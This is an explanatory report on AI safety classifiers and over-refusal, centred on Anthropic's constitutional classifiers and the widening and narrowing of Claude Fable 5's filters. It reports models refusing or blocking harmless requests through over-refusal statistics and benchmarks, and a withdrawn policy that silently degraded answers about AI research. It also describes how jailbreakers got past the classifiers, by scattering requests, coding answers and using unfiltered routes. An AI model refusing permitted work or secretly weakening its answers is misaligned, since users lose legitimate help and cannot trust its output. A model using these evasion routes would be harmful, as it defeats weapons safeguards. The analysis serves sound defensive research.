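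These attempts succeeded 86% of the time against the main model alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers, according to Anthropic. The classifiers increased computing costs by 23.7% and raised refusals on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points. In the sample of 5,000 conversations, that increase amounts to only about 19 extra refusals.

The added refusals are also unevenly distributed. The classifiers blocked 3.4% of 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, on top of the 3.6% that the model itself refused. That 3.4-point increase is about nine times the increase on ordinary traffic. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam for language models, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors at the same level of robustness, which suggests that some false alarms occur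 because the classifier can't interpret the chemistry well enough.

### Judging answers together with requests

By January 2026, Anthropic's testers had found two weaknesses in this design. Attackers could scatter a dangerous request across harmless-looking text and have the model reassemble it, or they could have the model give coded answers.

To fix this, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate request and answer classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which scores each answer together with its request. They needed no new training method because the existing request classifier worked well when given both sides of the conversation. The new system needed about 50% more compute, since a larger model now processed every answer.

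Attackers again tried to find universal jailbreaks, this time with eight CBRN questions. The main measure was the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of the eight questions, where each answer scores at least half as well as an unguarded model's. The table compares four systems, beginning with a rebuilt version of the 2025 design.

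| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attackers' queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Refusals in normal use | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production system with probes | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

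The exchange classifier had less than half the vulnerability rate of the older design, but the numbers are small. If the two were equally vulnerable and testers found each vulnerability independently, chance would produce a result this favourable to the exchange classifier about 25% of the time. The equivalent figure for the production system is about 15%. The systems also guarded different models during testing, and for the later two systems the team changed the rewards, replaced four of the questions and gave attackers sample questions with scoring checklists.

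The time testers took to find attacks gives some further support. Four attacks on the older design got the model to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Testers reported spending an average of 27 hours to find each one. Only one such attack worked on the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to find.

### A cheaper first stage

The cascade's small first classifier costs about a third as much to run as the larger second one, which sees only about 10% of traffic. Compared with running the larger one on everything, the total cost is

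1/3 + 10% × 1 = 0.43

The first stage accounts for 77% of that total. Newer models and more efficient software reduced compute further, and the whole system used less than a fifth as much as the exchange classifier, with almost the same vulnerability rate. No attack in the paid program got answers to every question that were as detailed as an unguarded model's, but experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks with considerable effort and automated tools.

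In the production system, a linear probe replaces the small classifier. An earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, had found that such probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model. At each token t, the probe calculates

zₜ = w · ψₜ + b

where ψₜ is the list of activations from all the main model's layers, and w and b are numbers set in training. A high score means the exchange looks harmful. To keep one odd word from triggering a flag, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training.

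They also had to deal with harmful answers that begin harmlessly. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, so ordinary training would teach the probe to treat a harmless opening as dangerous. The team instead weighted each token in proportion to exp(z̄ₜ), where z̄ₜ is the averaged score, so a token with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. Training therefore concentrates on the passages that look harmful in harmful exchanges and on those most likely to cause a false alarm in harmless ones.

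On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, the best probe missed 1.4% of attacks, nearly matching the classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. These false alarms matter less in the production system because the probe is only the first stage. About 5.5% of traffic reaches the second stage, where the final score combines the probe's score (weighted 55%) with the larger classifier's (45%). The combination works well because the two tend to make different mistakes.

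Cunningham and colleagues ran the production system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. It would have refused 0.05% of requests, which Anthropic describes as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The drop is only about a third when compared with the rebuilt version of the older design, which refused 0.073%, and the two systems developed in between refused less than the production system. In 1,736 hours of attacks, nobody found a way to get answers to all eight questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

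### What a wider constitution might cost

The attackers' questions, the recorded attacks and the constitutions behind these results all concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, or chemical weapons alone. The tests therefore can't show how well the method would detect cyberattacks or copied lyrics, or whether adding those goals would weaken weapons detection. No published experiment appears to have added categories to a constitutional classifier, changed nothing else, and then measured detection of the original categories again at the same false positive rate.

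Refusal rates from different versions offer a rough comparison, because one had a narrower constitution than the others.

| Version | Scope | Refusals on Anthropic's traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | CBRN | 44% |
| 2025, improved training with the prototype's constitution | CBRN | 1.74% |
| 2025, chemical weapons version | Chemical only | 0.38 points added |
| 2026, older design rebuilt | CBRN | 0.073% |
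| 2026, production system | CBRN | 0.050% |

In 2025, the refusal figure was 1.74% for the version with the wider scope and 0.38% for the chemical version. But the two versions also differed in their training data, and the figures may not measure quite the same thing. A year later, a rebuilt version of the older design covered all of CBRN with about a fifth of the chemical version's refusals. Training and thresholds therefore affected refusals far more than the difference in scope did. However, the four kinds of weapon are closely related, and all involve specialised science that few users ask about.

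Writing new categories is easy, since the constitution is plain language. In 2026, Anthropic widened its filters for Claude Fable 5, knowing that they would block many harmless biology requests. The difficulty is that every new category brings its own borderline content. If a share q of all traffic is close to the new category, and the filter wrongly blocks a share b of it, the new category adds

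q × b

to the false alarm rate, apart from requests that the filter already blocked by mistake.

Suppose 1% of a service's traffic is about chemistry, and the filter wrongly blocks 3.4% of it, as in the test on chemistry conversations. That adds 0.034 percentage points to the service's refusal rate. Now suppose the company extends the filter to cyberattacks, and 30% of its traffic is about programming. The same error rate would add about one point, or 20 times the production system's total refusal rate. To keep the addition below 0.05 points, the filter could wrongly block no more than 0.17% of programming requests. This is a realistic concern because requests for help with cyberattacks closely resemble legitimate security work and somewhat resemble ordinary coding, as Kramár and colleagues point out.

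Borderline content also takes computing power. In the production system, requests that reach the second stage use nearly all of the filter's compute. A new category that doubled the share of requests reaching that stage would nearly double the filter's compute, though from a low starting point of about 1% of the compute used to run Claude Opus 4.

### A constitution with 29 harmful policies

The closest example of a wide constitutional classifier is a request filter from the company Astroware AI, described in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026). Its constitution has 29 policies on harms ranging from biological weapons to defamation and copyright. For each narrow type of harm, the developers generated harmless examples with the same subject and vocabulary. For instance, they included questions about how investigators find the cause of a fire alongside requests for help with arson.

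Of the 1.26 million training examples, 48% are harmless but close to a specific harm, and 35% are harmful. Astroware also sets a separate threshold for each of the filter's 75 output labels.

The smaller of the two HaloGuard models caught 90.5% of harmful requests on average across seven public tests and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. These results can't be compared with Anthropic's figures, which come from ordinary traffic. HaloGuard's results also don't include a version with fewer policies or a separate score for weapons.

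One kind of expansion did weaken the filter. When the developers first added training examples in other languages, harmless translations grew to about two thirds of the data, and the filter caught fewer harmful requests in English. The developers then capped the number of examples per language on each topic and protected the original English examples from removal. They don't report how much detection fell or how much of the loss these changes reversed. Adding languages is different from adding goals, but a company that adds thousands of examples about brand rules could dilute its weapons data in the same way.

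Results from other broad filters suggest that a filter can cover many harms and still recognise requests about weapons. In *BELLS-O* (2026), 24 systems caught an average of 90.5% of harmful CBRN requests, though results varied widely. Llama Guard 4 caught 95% of the CBRN items in one part of the study, and Qwen3Guard in strict mode caught all of them. But strict mode also had a high false alarm rate in the comparison by Ovalle and colleagues.

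### Why the same filter may suit some goals better than others

Sharma and colleagues offer a simple model of why a filter that sometimes fails can still prevent weapons development. They assume that a dangerous project has many steps and that someone with an unguarded model completes each one with a probability of 95%. With the filter, based on their most successful attacker, the person gets a full answer 60% of the time and a partial answer the other 40%, which lowers the chance of completing that step to 50%. The average chance per step is then

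0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%

The chance of completing every step of a 50-step project falls from about 8% (0.95⁵⁰) to about 0.0002% (0.77⁵⁰). The team stresses that this is only an illustration. Real steps depend on each other, and people can recover from mistakes by asking again.

The same arithmetic shows a much smaller benefit when one success is enough. A user who wants song lyrics needs one answer, so the chance of success would fall only from 95% to 77%. A company that added a copyright rule and wanted strong protection would need a much lower threshold for that rule, which would cause more false alarms. It would also need a different test, because counting universal jailbreaks is a poor way to measure protection against harms that take one answer.

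There is weak evidence that a broader idea of harm can interfere with a narrow one. Sharma and colleagues used the same data to train classifiers from three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The version with no assistant training produced better classifiers than the one trained to be helpful, honest and harmless. They suggest that the harmlessness training had taught the model to treat every discussion of explosives as dangerous, while the constitution covers only those connected with chemical weapons. But the third version, trained only to be helpful, also produced worse classifiers, so the cause may be assistant training in general.

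A wider filter also needs more testing. Anthropic says it can respond to a new jailbreak by generating similar ones and training a new classifier on them. If one classifier covered ten unrelated goals, retraining it to fix any of them could change its scores for weapons, so the company would have to retest weapons detection each time. Attackers spent over 1,700 hours on the production system with eight questions from one field. The same effort for each of ten fields would take more than 17,000 hours.

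## How Anthropic's filters widened with Claude Fable 5

Between June and October 2026, Anthropic widened the filters on its strongest public model, made one stricter, and later narrowed two. False alarms rose when the rules were broad and fell after the company narrowed them. But no published figure appears to show whether the filters got better or worse at catching requests about biological weapons.

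Most of the expansion concerned severe harms, so this is mainly a case of a safety filter covering more kinds of danger. Two of the new goals are harder to classify: stopping other companies from copying the model and limiting its help with building advanced AI.

### The June launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, together with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. In biology, the company's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of queries related to bioweapons, according to Anthropic's launch announcement. Fable 5's classifiers covered three areas:

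- cybersecurity, including the exploitation of software flaws and other offensive work, such as moving through a network after a break-in
- biology and chemistry, where the filter caught most requests on either subject
- distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers

Flagged requests fell back to Claude Opus 4.8, and the system told the user about the switch.

Anthropic gave two reasons for widening the filters beyond bioweapons. It worried that well-resourced groups might use the model for dangerous biological research, and its models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, models predicted how genetic changes would affect the way the outer shell of a gene therapy virus assembles. Models of Fable 5's class beat specialised protein models without being trained for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

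Anthropic also wanted to release the model quickly. It later explained that waiting for a more precise biology filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

The filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That sounds far higher than the 0.05% of requests that Anthropic's earlier CBRN filter would have refused, but a session can contain many requests. If each request triggers a filter with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one fallback in a session of n requests is

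1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A 5% rate per session would then mean that 0.26% of requests trigger a filter if sessions have 20 requests, and 0.05% if they have 100. In practice, fallbacks cluster. A biology student might get one after every question, while most programmers get none. The average is therefore a poor measure of how the filters affected people who work in the restricted fields.

### Complaints about blocked work

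Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, acknowledged to Fortune (2026) that the filters would block some benign requests at first. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

The filters also made independent testing harder. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* points out that a score without the classifiers describes a model the public can't use, while a score with them may be out of date as soon as Anthropic adjusts them. Outside measurements of false alarms can go out of date in the same way. For *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, seconds0 put harmless exam questions to Fable 5 and, for comparison, Opus 4.8, and warned that the results describe the filter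 only at the time of the test.

The false alarms came mostly from the filters, since the model itself rarely refuses harmless requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Fable 5.1 reports tests of both versions without the extra filters. Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects with no system prompt (standing instructions from the operator) and 0.59% with the one used on Claude.ai.

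### A hidden limit on AI research

Anthropic also limited Fable 5's help in a fourth area, without telling the user when it did so. According to the company's description, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), the limit applied to requests about building frontier language models, such as designing AI chips or the systems that train a model across many computers. Instead of switching models, the system would make Fable 5 less effective, for example by changing the user's prompt or the model's activations.

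Anthropic justified the limit by arguing that recent models can speed up their own development. It estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. That share of traffic is more than half the share of requests that the CBRN filter would have refused.

A hidden limit also makes false alarms harder to find. A programmer who gets a poor answer about chip design can't tell whether the model failed or the safeguard limited the answer, so the model's developer receives fewer reports of false alarms.

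Willison objected to a model that silently corrupts its answers to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. He later added that the company had withdrawn the policy after widespread outrage among researchers. Anthropic still pursues the goal visibly, through the refusal category for competing AI models.

### A stricter cyber filter in July

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. The controls barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

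Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and describes the work involved as routine cyber defence. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but Anthropic doesn't say how many more.

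This is the case's clearest example of a company accepting more false alarms to catch more of what it wanted to block. But the 99% figure describes one technique that, in Anthropic's view, exposed no special danger, and it doesn't measure how many serious cyberattack requests the filter catches.

Anthropic explains many of the false alarms as a deliberate safety margin. Its cyber classifiers distinguish four kinds of request, which Anthropic set out in July:

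| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block for general users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates, studying for certificates | Allow |

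The filter blocks much of the third category as a safety margin, to reduce the chance of missing something in the second. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A wide margin also gives some protection against attackers, because an attacker who gets slightly past the filter may get answers only to requests that were probably harmless.

Anthropic leaves fraud, game cheating and web scraping out of the cyber classifiers' scope, and it handles some of the excluded topics with separate classifiers. Biology also has a separate classifier, so adding a cyber rule shouldn't change the biology classifier's scores, though it could if one network learned both tasks.

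The filters still draw on a limited staff. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards by moving people from other teams. It doesn't say whether any of those people had worked on biology.

### New biology rules in August

On August 7, Anthropic replaced the biology filter with one trained on a rewritten constitution. Staff spent several weeks describing harmless uses in more detail and took advice from experts inside and outside the company. In Anthropic's tests, the new filter reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across the company's products.

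Users could now get Fable 5's help with laboratory results, symptoms and biology lessons, and health workers could get more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, by then Claude Opus 5. Intent is hard to judge in these fields. The developers of the blood pressure drug captopril, for instance, began by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

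The 85% drop in fallbacks shows how broad the launch filter was. If the new filter still catches everything that Anthropic's revised rules restrict, at least 85% of the original fallbacks would have been unnecessary under those rules.

But the reduction doesn't show whether the filter still catches everything it should. Suppose the launch filter blocked 80% of harmless biology requests, and Anthropic had reached the 85% reduction just by raising the threshold. The filter would then block 12% of them. In the bell-curve model used earlier for shared false-alarm budgets, the effect depends on how far apart the average scores of harmless and dangerous requests are:

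1. If they are 3 standard deviations apart, the filter goes from missing fewer than one in 1,000 dangerous requests to missing 34.
2. If they are 5 standard deviations apart, it misses fewer than one in 1,000 both before and after.

Anthropic also retrained the filter, which may have made it better at separating the two groups. If so, the loss could be smaller than in this example, or zero. The company says only that it checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful content and dual-use research. It gives no detection rate for either version, and "generally" leaves room for some loss.

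### Looser cyber rules in September

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1. Axios reported that medical and biology questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions, and that some users could see about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. The 85% figure probably refers to the August reduction rather than a new one, because Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

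ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* describes the 60% drop in interventions as a reduction in false positives, but interventions also include correct blocks. A filter could intervene less often because it makes fewer mistakes, because it misses more attacks, or because the rules now permit more.

Fable 5.1 now lets any user search for vulnerabilities in source code, the code programmers write. It still blocks searches in compiled programs, which computers run, because attackers often have no access to the source code. Anthropic also reports fewer blocks on secure coding, fixing known flaws and responding to attacks, although Fable 5.1 still blocks more of this defensive work than Claude Opus 5 does.

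Anthropic published a detection test for cyber requests but not for biology. Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged essentially all of the harmful requests in a test set. In a separate test with an automated attacker, they held up about as well as Fable 5's. Outside testers also found few weaknesses. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. An automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan got useful information on two of 200 queries, both dual-use.

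These results suggest that Anthropic reduced false alarms without a large loss in cyber detection, but a smaller loss would be hard to see. If a filter catches every item in a test, the test may be too easy to show whether the filter has become better or worse at catching harder items. The labels also have to match the current rules, and some searches for vulnerabilities in source code that Anthropic wanted to block in July may count as allowed in September. A perfect score under the new rules therefore doesn't mean that the filter still catches everything the old rules covered.

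### Filtering against distillation

Of everything Fable 5 filters for, distillation is the least clearly related to preventing severe harm. AI companies routinely use the technique to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using it on Claude without permission, generating more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

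In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new defences had cut the amount of data distillation campaigns collect by 90% to 99%. Quotations in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) show that the figure refers to Claude's reasoning, the text it writes before its final answer.

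Opus 4.8's reasoning is valuable for training other models, according to Xu Chao's article *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. A model trained on full records of that reasoning scored 80.4% on a programming test, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Anthropic's defences restrict access to the reasoning, use a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract it, and make repeated attempts more expensive.

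The classifier wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026). Xu describes this as close to the level of Anthropic's bioweapons safeguards. A rate of 0.1% would be twice the share of requests that the CBRN filter would have refused, so the distillation filter alone could exceed the CBRN filter's entire false-alarm budget. Nothing published suggests that Anthropic raised the CBRN filter's threshold to compensate.

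False alarms from this filter can also cost users money. Since September 24, Anthropic has charged for blocked requests if the safeguard that blocked them has a false positive rate below 0.1%.

Anthropic defends the filter mainly on safety grounds, arguing that stopping Claude from helping with bioweapons achieves little if another company can release a copy with weaker filters. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August safety report, accepts the need to prevent copying. But he notes that users see less of the model's reasoning as a result, which makes it harder for them to tell what the model is doing.

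Anthropic also has a clear commercial interest in blocking distillation. It complained in February that competitors could acquire its models' abilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of developing them. Willison criticized the hidden limit on AI research for serving Anthropic's own goals, and that criticism applies to blocking distillation too. The programming test measures an ability that customers pay for, although programming skill overlaps with hacking.

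However, Xu reports that Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers, who were paying customers using trillions of tokens. That weakens the idea that the company is after short-term profit, but it doesn't rule out a longer-term commercial motive, since cheap copies of its models could take away more revenue than the distillers paid.

The safety argument for blocking copying is strongest when the copied material concerns biology or hacking. It is weaker for general writing or office work, where copying mainly threatens sales. A classifier that blocks extraction of reasoning on any subject serves both safety and commercial purposes, and readers can't tell from its results which matters more to the company.

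### The missing figure for bioweapons

The public evidence on Fable 5's filters is much better for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 had complied with none of the harmful cyber requests sent by one outside partner. Anthropic gave no comparable result for biology. The August announcement includes only the drop in fallbacks, and the September system card includes detection results for the cyber filter.

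The system card reports that, in long conversations about biological weapons with no filters or system prompt, Mythos 5.1 gave appropriate responses less often than Mythos 5. Anthropic says that the Claude.ai system prompt and the production safeguards help make up the difference. The filter therefore has more dangerous answers to stop, but this isn't evidence that the filter itself got worse.

Reports of actual misuse can't be used to calculate a detection rate either. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes operations that the company found and disrupted, so it can't include misuse that nobody noticed.

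Without a test comparing the June and August biology filters, it is unclear how, if at all, the August change affected bioweapons detection.

### Eleven months without the biology filter

The largest known failure of Anthropic's bioweapons safeguards came from where the classifiers ran, not how well they recognised danger. From May 2025 to April 2026, they didn't run on traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its risk report of August 14.

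The cause was a software flag meant only for internal use. It switched off blocking and logging, so flagged exchanges never reached a reviewer. Outside companies had vetted the contractors, and many of those companies lacked checks that would have stopped someone seeking help with a weapon.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams on the same system. Of the other 440, 378 came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the tests. They found a handful of conversations with possible dual uses but no clearly concerning misuse.

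The wider filters can't have caused this gap, because it opened 13 months before Fable 5's launch and closed about two months before it. There is also no sign that the number of goals made the classifier less accurate, since the traffic never reached it. Complexity may still have contributed, because the failure came from an exception to the normal rules. Each new exception creates another chance to switch off a safeguard for the wrong people, and Anthropic now relaxes its biology and cyber safeguards separately for different groups of approved users.

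Tests of a classifier's accuracy don't reveal gaps like this. If a filter catches a share d of the dangerous requests it sees, and it sees a share c of them, the overall detection rate is

c × d

If a filter checks only 90% of dangerous requests and catches 95% of those, it catches about 86% overall. If attackers learn which route avoids the filter, the share it checks can fall much further. Mowshowitz similarly writes that someone who claims to have beaten the classifiers may well have used a route that avoids them.

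The same contractor platforms had a second failure. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. One of these models was Mythos Preview, an early model of the same class as Fable 5. For about two weeks of that access, it had no blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

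The company considers it very unlikely that the eleven-month gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it raised its February assessment of the risk its models pose from very low to low, and said the discovery makes it more likely that similar problems remain undiscovered.

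## How over-refusal trades against detection

A company can reduce over-refusal, which means blocking or refusing harmless requests, by raising the filter's threshold or by building a classifier that separates harmless from dangerous requests more accurately. Raising the threshold means the filter catches fewer dangerous requests, but a more accurate classifier can reduce over-refusal without lowering detection. People arguing about over-refusal often don't distinguish between these two changes.

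### Two ways to cut false alarms

In the earlier bell-curve examples, the filter's average scores for harmless and dangerous requests are 3 standard deviations apart. Each threshold gives a false positive rate and a detection rate, and these pairs form a curve.

```
Dangerous requests caught
100% |                             .  .  .   3
 95% |             .  .  .  .  .
 90% |       . 2
 85% |    .
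 80% |  .
 75% | 1
     +------------------------------------------
     0%        5%        10%       15%       20%
              Harmless requests flagged
```

1. With a high threshold, the filter flags 1% of harmless requests and catches 75% of dangerous ones.
2. With a lower threshold, it flags 5% and catches 91%.
3. With a very low threshold, it flags 20% and catches 98%.

Moving from point 1 to point 2 raises the false alarm rate by 4 percentage points and the detection rate by 16. Moving from point 2 to point 3 raises the false alarm rate by 15 points and the detection rate by only 7.

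Changing the threshold only moves the filter along this curve. A classifier with a separation of 4 has a higher curve. It can catch 95% of dangerous requests while flagging 1% of harmless ones, which is better than point 2 on both measures.

Anthropic's tests of its models without the extra filters include an example of each change. Adding the Claude.ai system prompt raised the share of harmful requests that Fable 5.1 handled safely from 94.7% to 99.5%, but it also raised the share of harmless requests that the model refused from 0% to 0.34%. Three other Claude models moved the same way, as if along a trade-off curve. But with the prompt, Fable 5.1 also did better on both measures than Sonnet 5, which handled 99.2% of harmful requests safely and refused 1.54% of harmless ones.

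### From early benchmarks to current models

An early test of over-refusal, *XSTest* (2023), consists of 250 handwritten safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. *XSTest* attributes false refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning that models react too strongly to particular words. One version of Meta's Llama 2 refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, calling the question "not meaningful".

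Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, automatically generated prompts that sound risky but are meant to be harmless. A language model with few safety restrictions wrote harmful prompts and rewrote each one into five of these. A panel of three other models then removed any it classified as harmful, leaving 80,000. About 1,300 of the remaining prompts, each refused by at least three leading models, form a harder subset called OR-Bench-Hard.

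Cui and colleagues tested 32 models on the hard subset of harmless prompts and on about 600 harmful ones. Models that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean the two rankings were identical). The researchers conclude that for most models, greater safety comes with more over-refusal.

Despite the correlation, models can differ in how many more harmless prompts they refuse when they refuse more harmful ones. When the team told models to be both safe and helpful, GPT-3.5 refused about 35 percentage points more of the harmful prompts and 55 points more of the harmless ones. Mistral Large refused about 20 points more of the harmful prompts and only 10 points more of the harmless ones.

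Some refusals in the hard subset may also be correct. Cui and colleagues calculate that if 10% of the generated prompts were harmful before the panel checked them, about 1.8% of those that passed would still be harmful. A set of 80,000 would then contain about 1,440 harmful prompts, more than the whole hard subset. Selecting prompts that several models refused would tend to pick out the harmful ones.

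In August 2026, Jordan ran six newer models on both tests for *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*. The table also includes FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts, and StrongREJECT, a set of harmful ones. Each figure is the share of prompts that the model refused or the classifier blocked.

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject | StrongREJECT (harmful) |
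|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, refusals by the model | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 80.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, blocks by its classifier | 1.2% | 17.4% | 13.0% | 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 94.9% |

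XSTest is now too easy to reveal differences between these models, but the other two sets of harmless prompts still do. Models that refuse more harmless prompts still tend to refuse more harmful ones, though how many more varies. Gemini 3 Flash refused about a quarter as many OR-Bench-Hard prompts as GPT-5 mini, while its refusal rate on harmful prompts was only 2.5 percentage points lower.

The Opus 5 rows matter most for filters, because the model's classifier caused nearly three quarters of its refusals on OR-Bench-Hard. Most of those refusals would remain even if the model itself judged every prompt correctly. The classifier also blocked about the same share of OR-Bench-Hard as of StrongREJECT. Anthropic built it for a few subjects such as cyberattacks, and much of StrongREJECT concerns other harms, so the similar rates don't show that it can't detect harmful prompts. On JailbreakBench,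 which has comparable harmless and harmful prompts, the classifier blocked 4% of the harmless ones and 18.6% of the harmful ones.

### How a restriction spreads to harmless requests

A classifier or model learns what to refuse from examples, and harmful examples contain many harmless words. For instance, a request for help making a fake testimonial video also mentions making a video. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn to refuse these harmless parts too.

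The team removed only the harmful intent from harmful training prompts. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open the cabinet legally and retrieve them. Before refusal training, a version of Llama 3 with its safety training removed refused 4% of these harmless prompts. It refused all of them after training only on harmful examples, and 71% when the training also included ordinary harmless requests. It still refused 45% of rewrites that kept little of the original wording, such as a question about safely obtaining documents from an office.

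Xue and colleagues then compared two sets of harmless training examples. One was Alpaca, a general collection of about 22,000 instructions. The other had only 248 examples, which they made from the harmful prompts using the method above.

| Training of the Llama 3 model | School maths refused | Database questions refused | Everyday requests refused | OR-Bench-Hard refused | Harmful requests not refused |
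|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1% | 5% | 17% | 86% |
| Refusals plus general examples | 96% | 99% | 57% | 100% | 1% |
| Refusals plus matched examples | 1% | 5% | 21% | 59% | 8% |

With the general examples, refusals extended even to school maths. The matched examples almost eliminated these refusals but lowered detection by about seven points. Harmless programming requests can also trigger refusals, since database commands include "drop", "inject" and "execute".

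The size of the effect may be unusual, because the team detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", and because a model that refuses 96% of school maths questions is far worse than any commercial product. The training method also mattered, since the model refused no maths questions with either training set when the team used reinforcement learning instead of imitation. The matched examples reduced refusals on OR-Bench-Hard from 98% to 57%, but the share of harmful requests not refused on another test, HEx-PHI, rose from 0.3% to 9.7%. Part of the improvement on OR-Bench-Hard therefore came from the model refusing less overall.

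A filter could overgeneralize an unrelated goal in the same way. If a shop trains its filter to flag requests for a rival's prices, the filter may learn to flag any question about prices, and training on general chat examples may not correct this.

Filters on current products still react to wording. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) gave models choices between a sure outcome and a gamble. On one task, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure outcome came first, although the order doesn't make the question any more or less dangerous. Two earlier Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, refused none of the tasks.

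A restriction on one subject can also block work with a different purpose. *GlobeBench* (2026) tests how well 20 models can simulate an environment in text. Anthropic's safeguards blocked 80% of the items for Fable 5, 64% for Opus 5, and about 41% for both Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. The stated reason for nearly all of these blocks was a restriction on cyber content. No other company's safeguards blocked any items. Some items may describe real security work, but the task was to predict what happens next in a simulation.

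The pattern is similar in biology. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 92% of attempts at the 12 benign research prompts. Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek R1 refused almost none of the full set, which also includes riskier prompts, so a low refusal rate isn't always a good result.

However, current models respond mainly to the type of output requested, at least in borderline cases that Jordan tested. Jordan took 265 requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, that a model refused only some of the time. When Jordan rewrote them as requests to explain the same topic, 263 got an answer every time.

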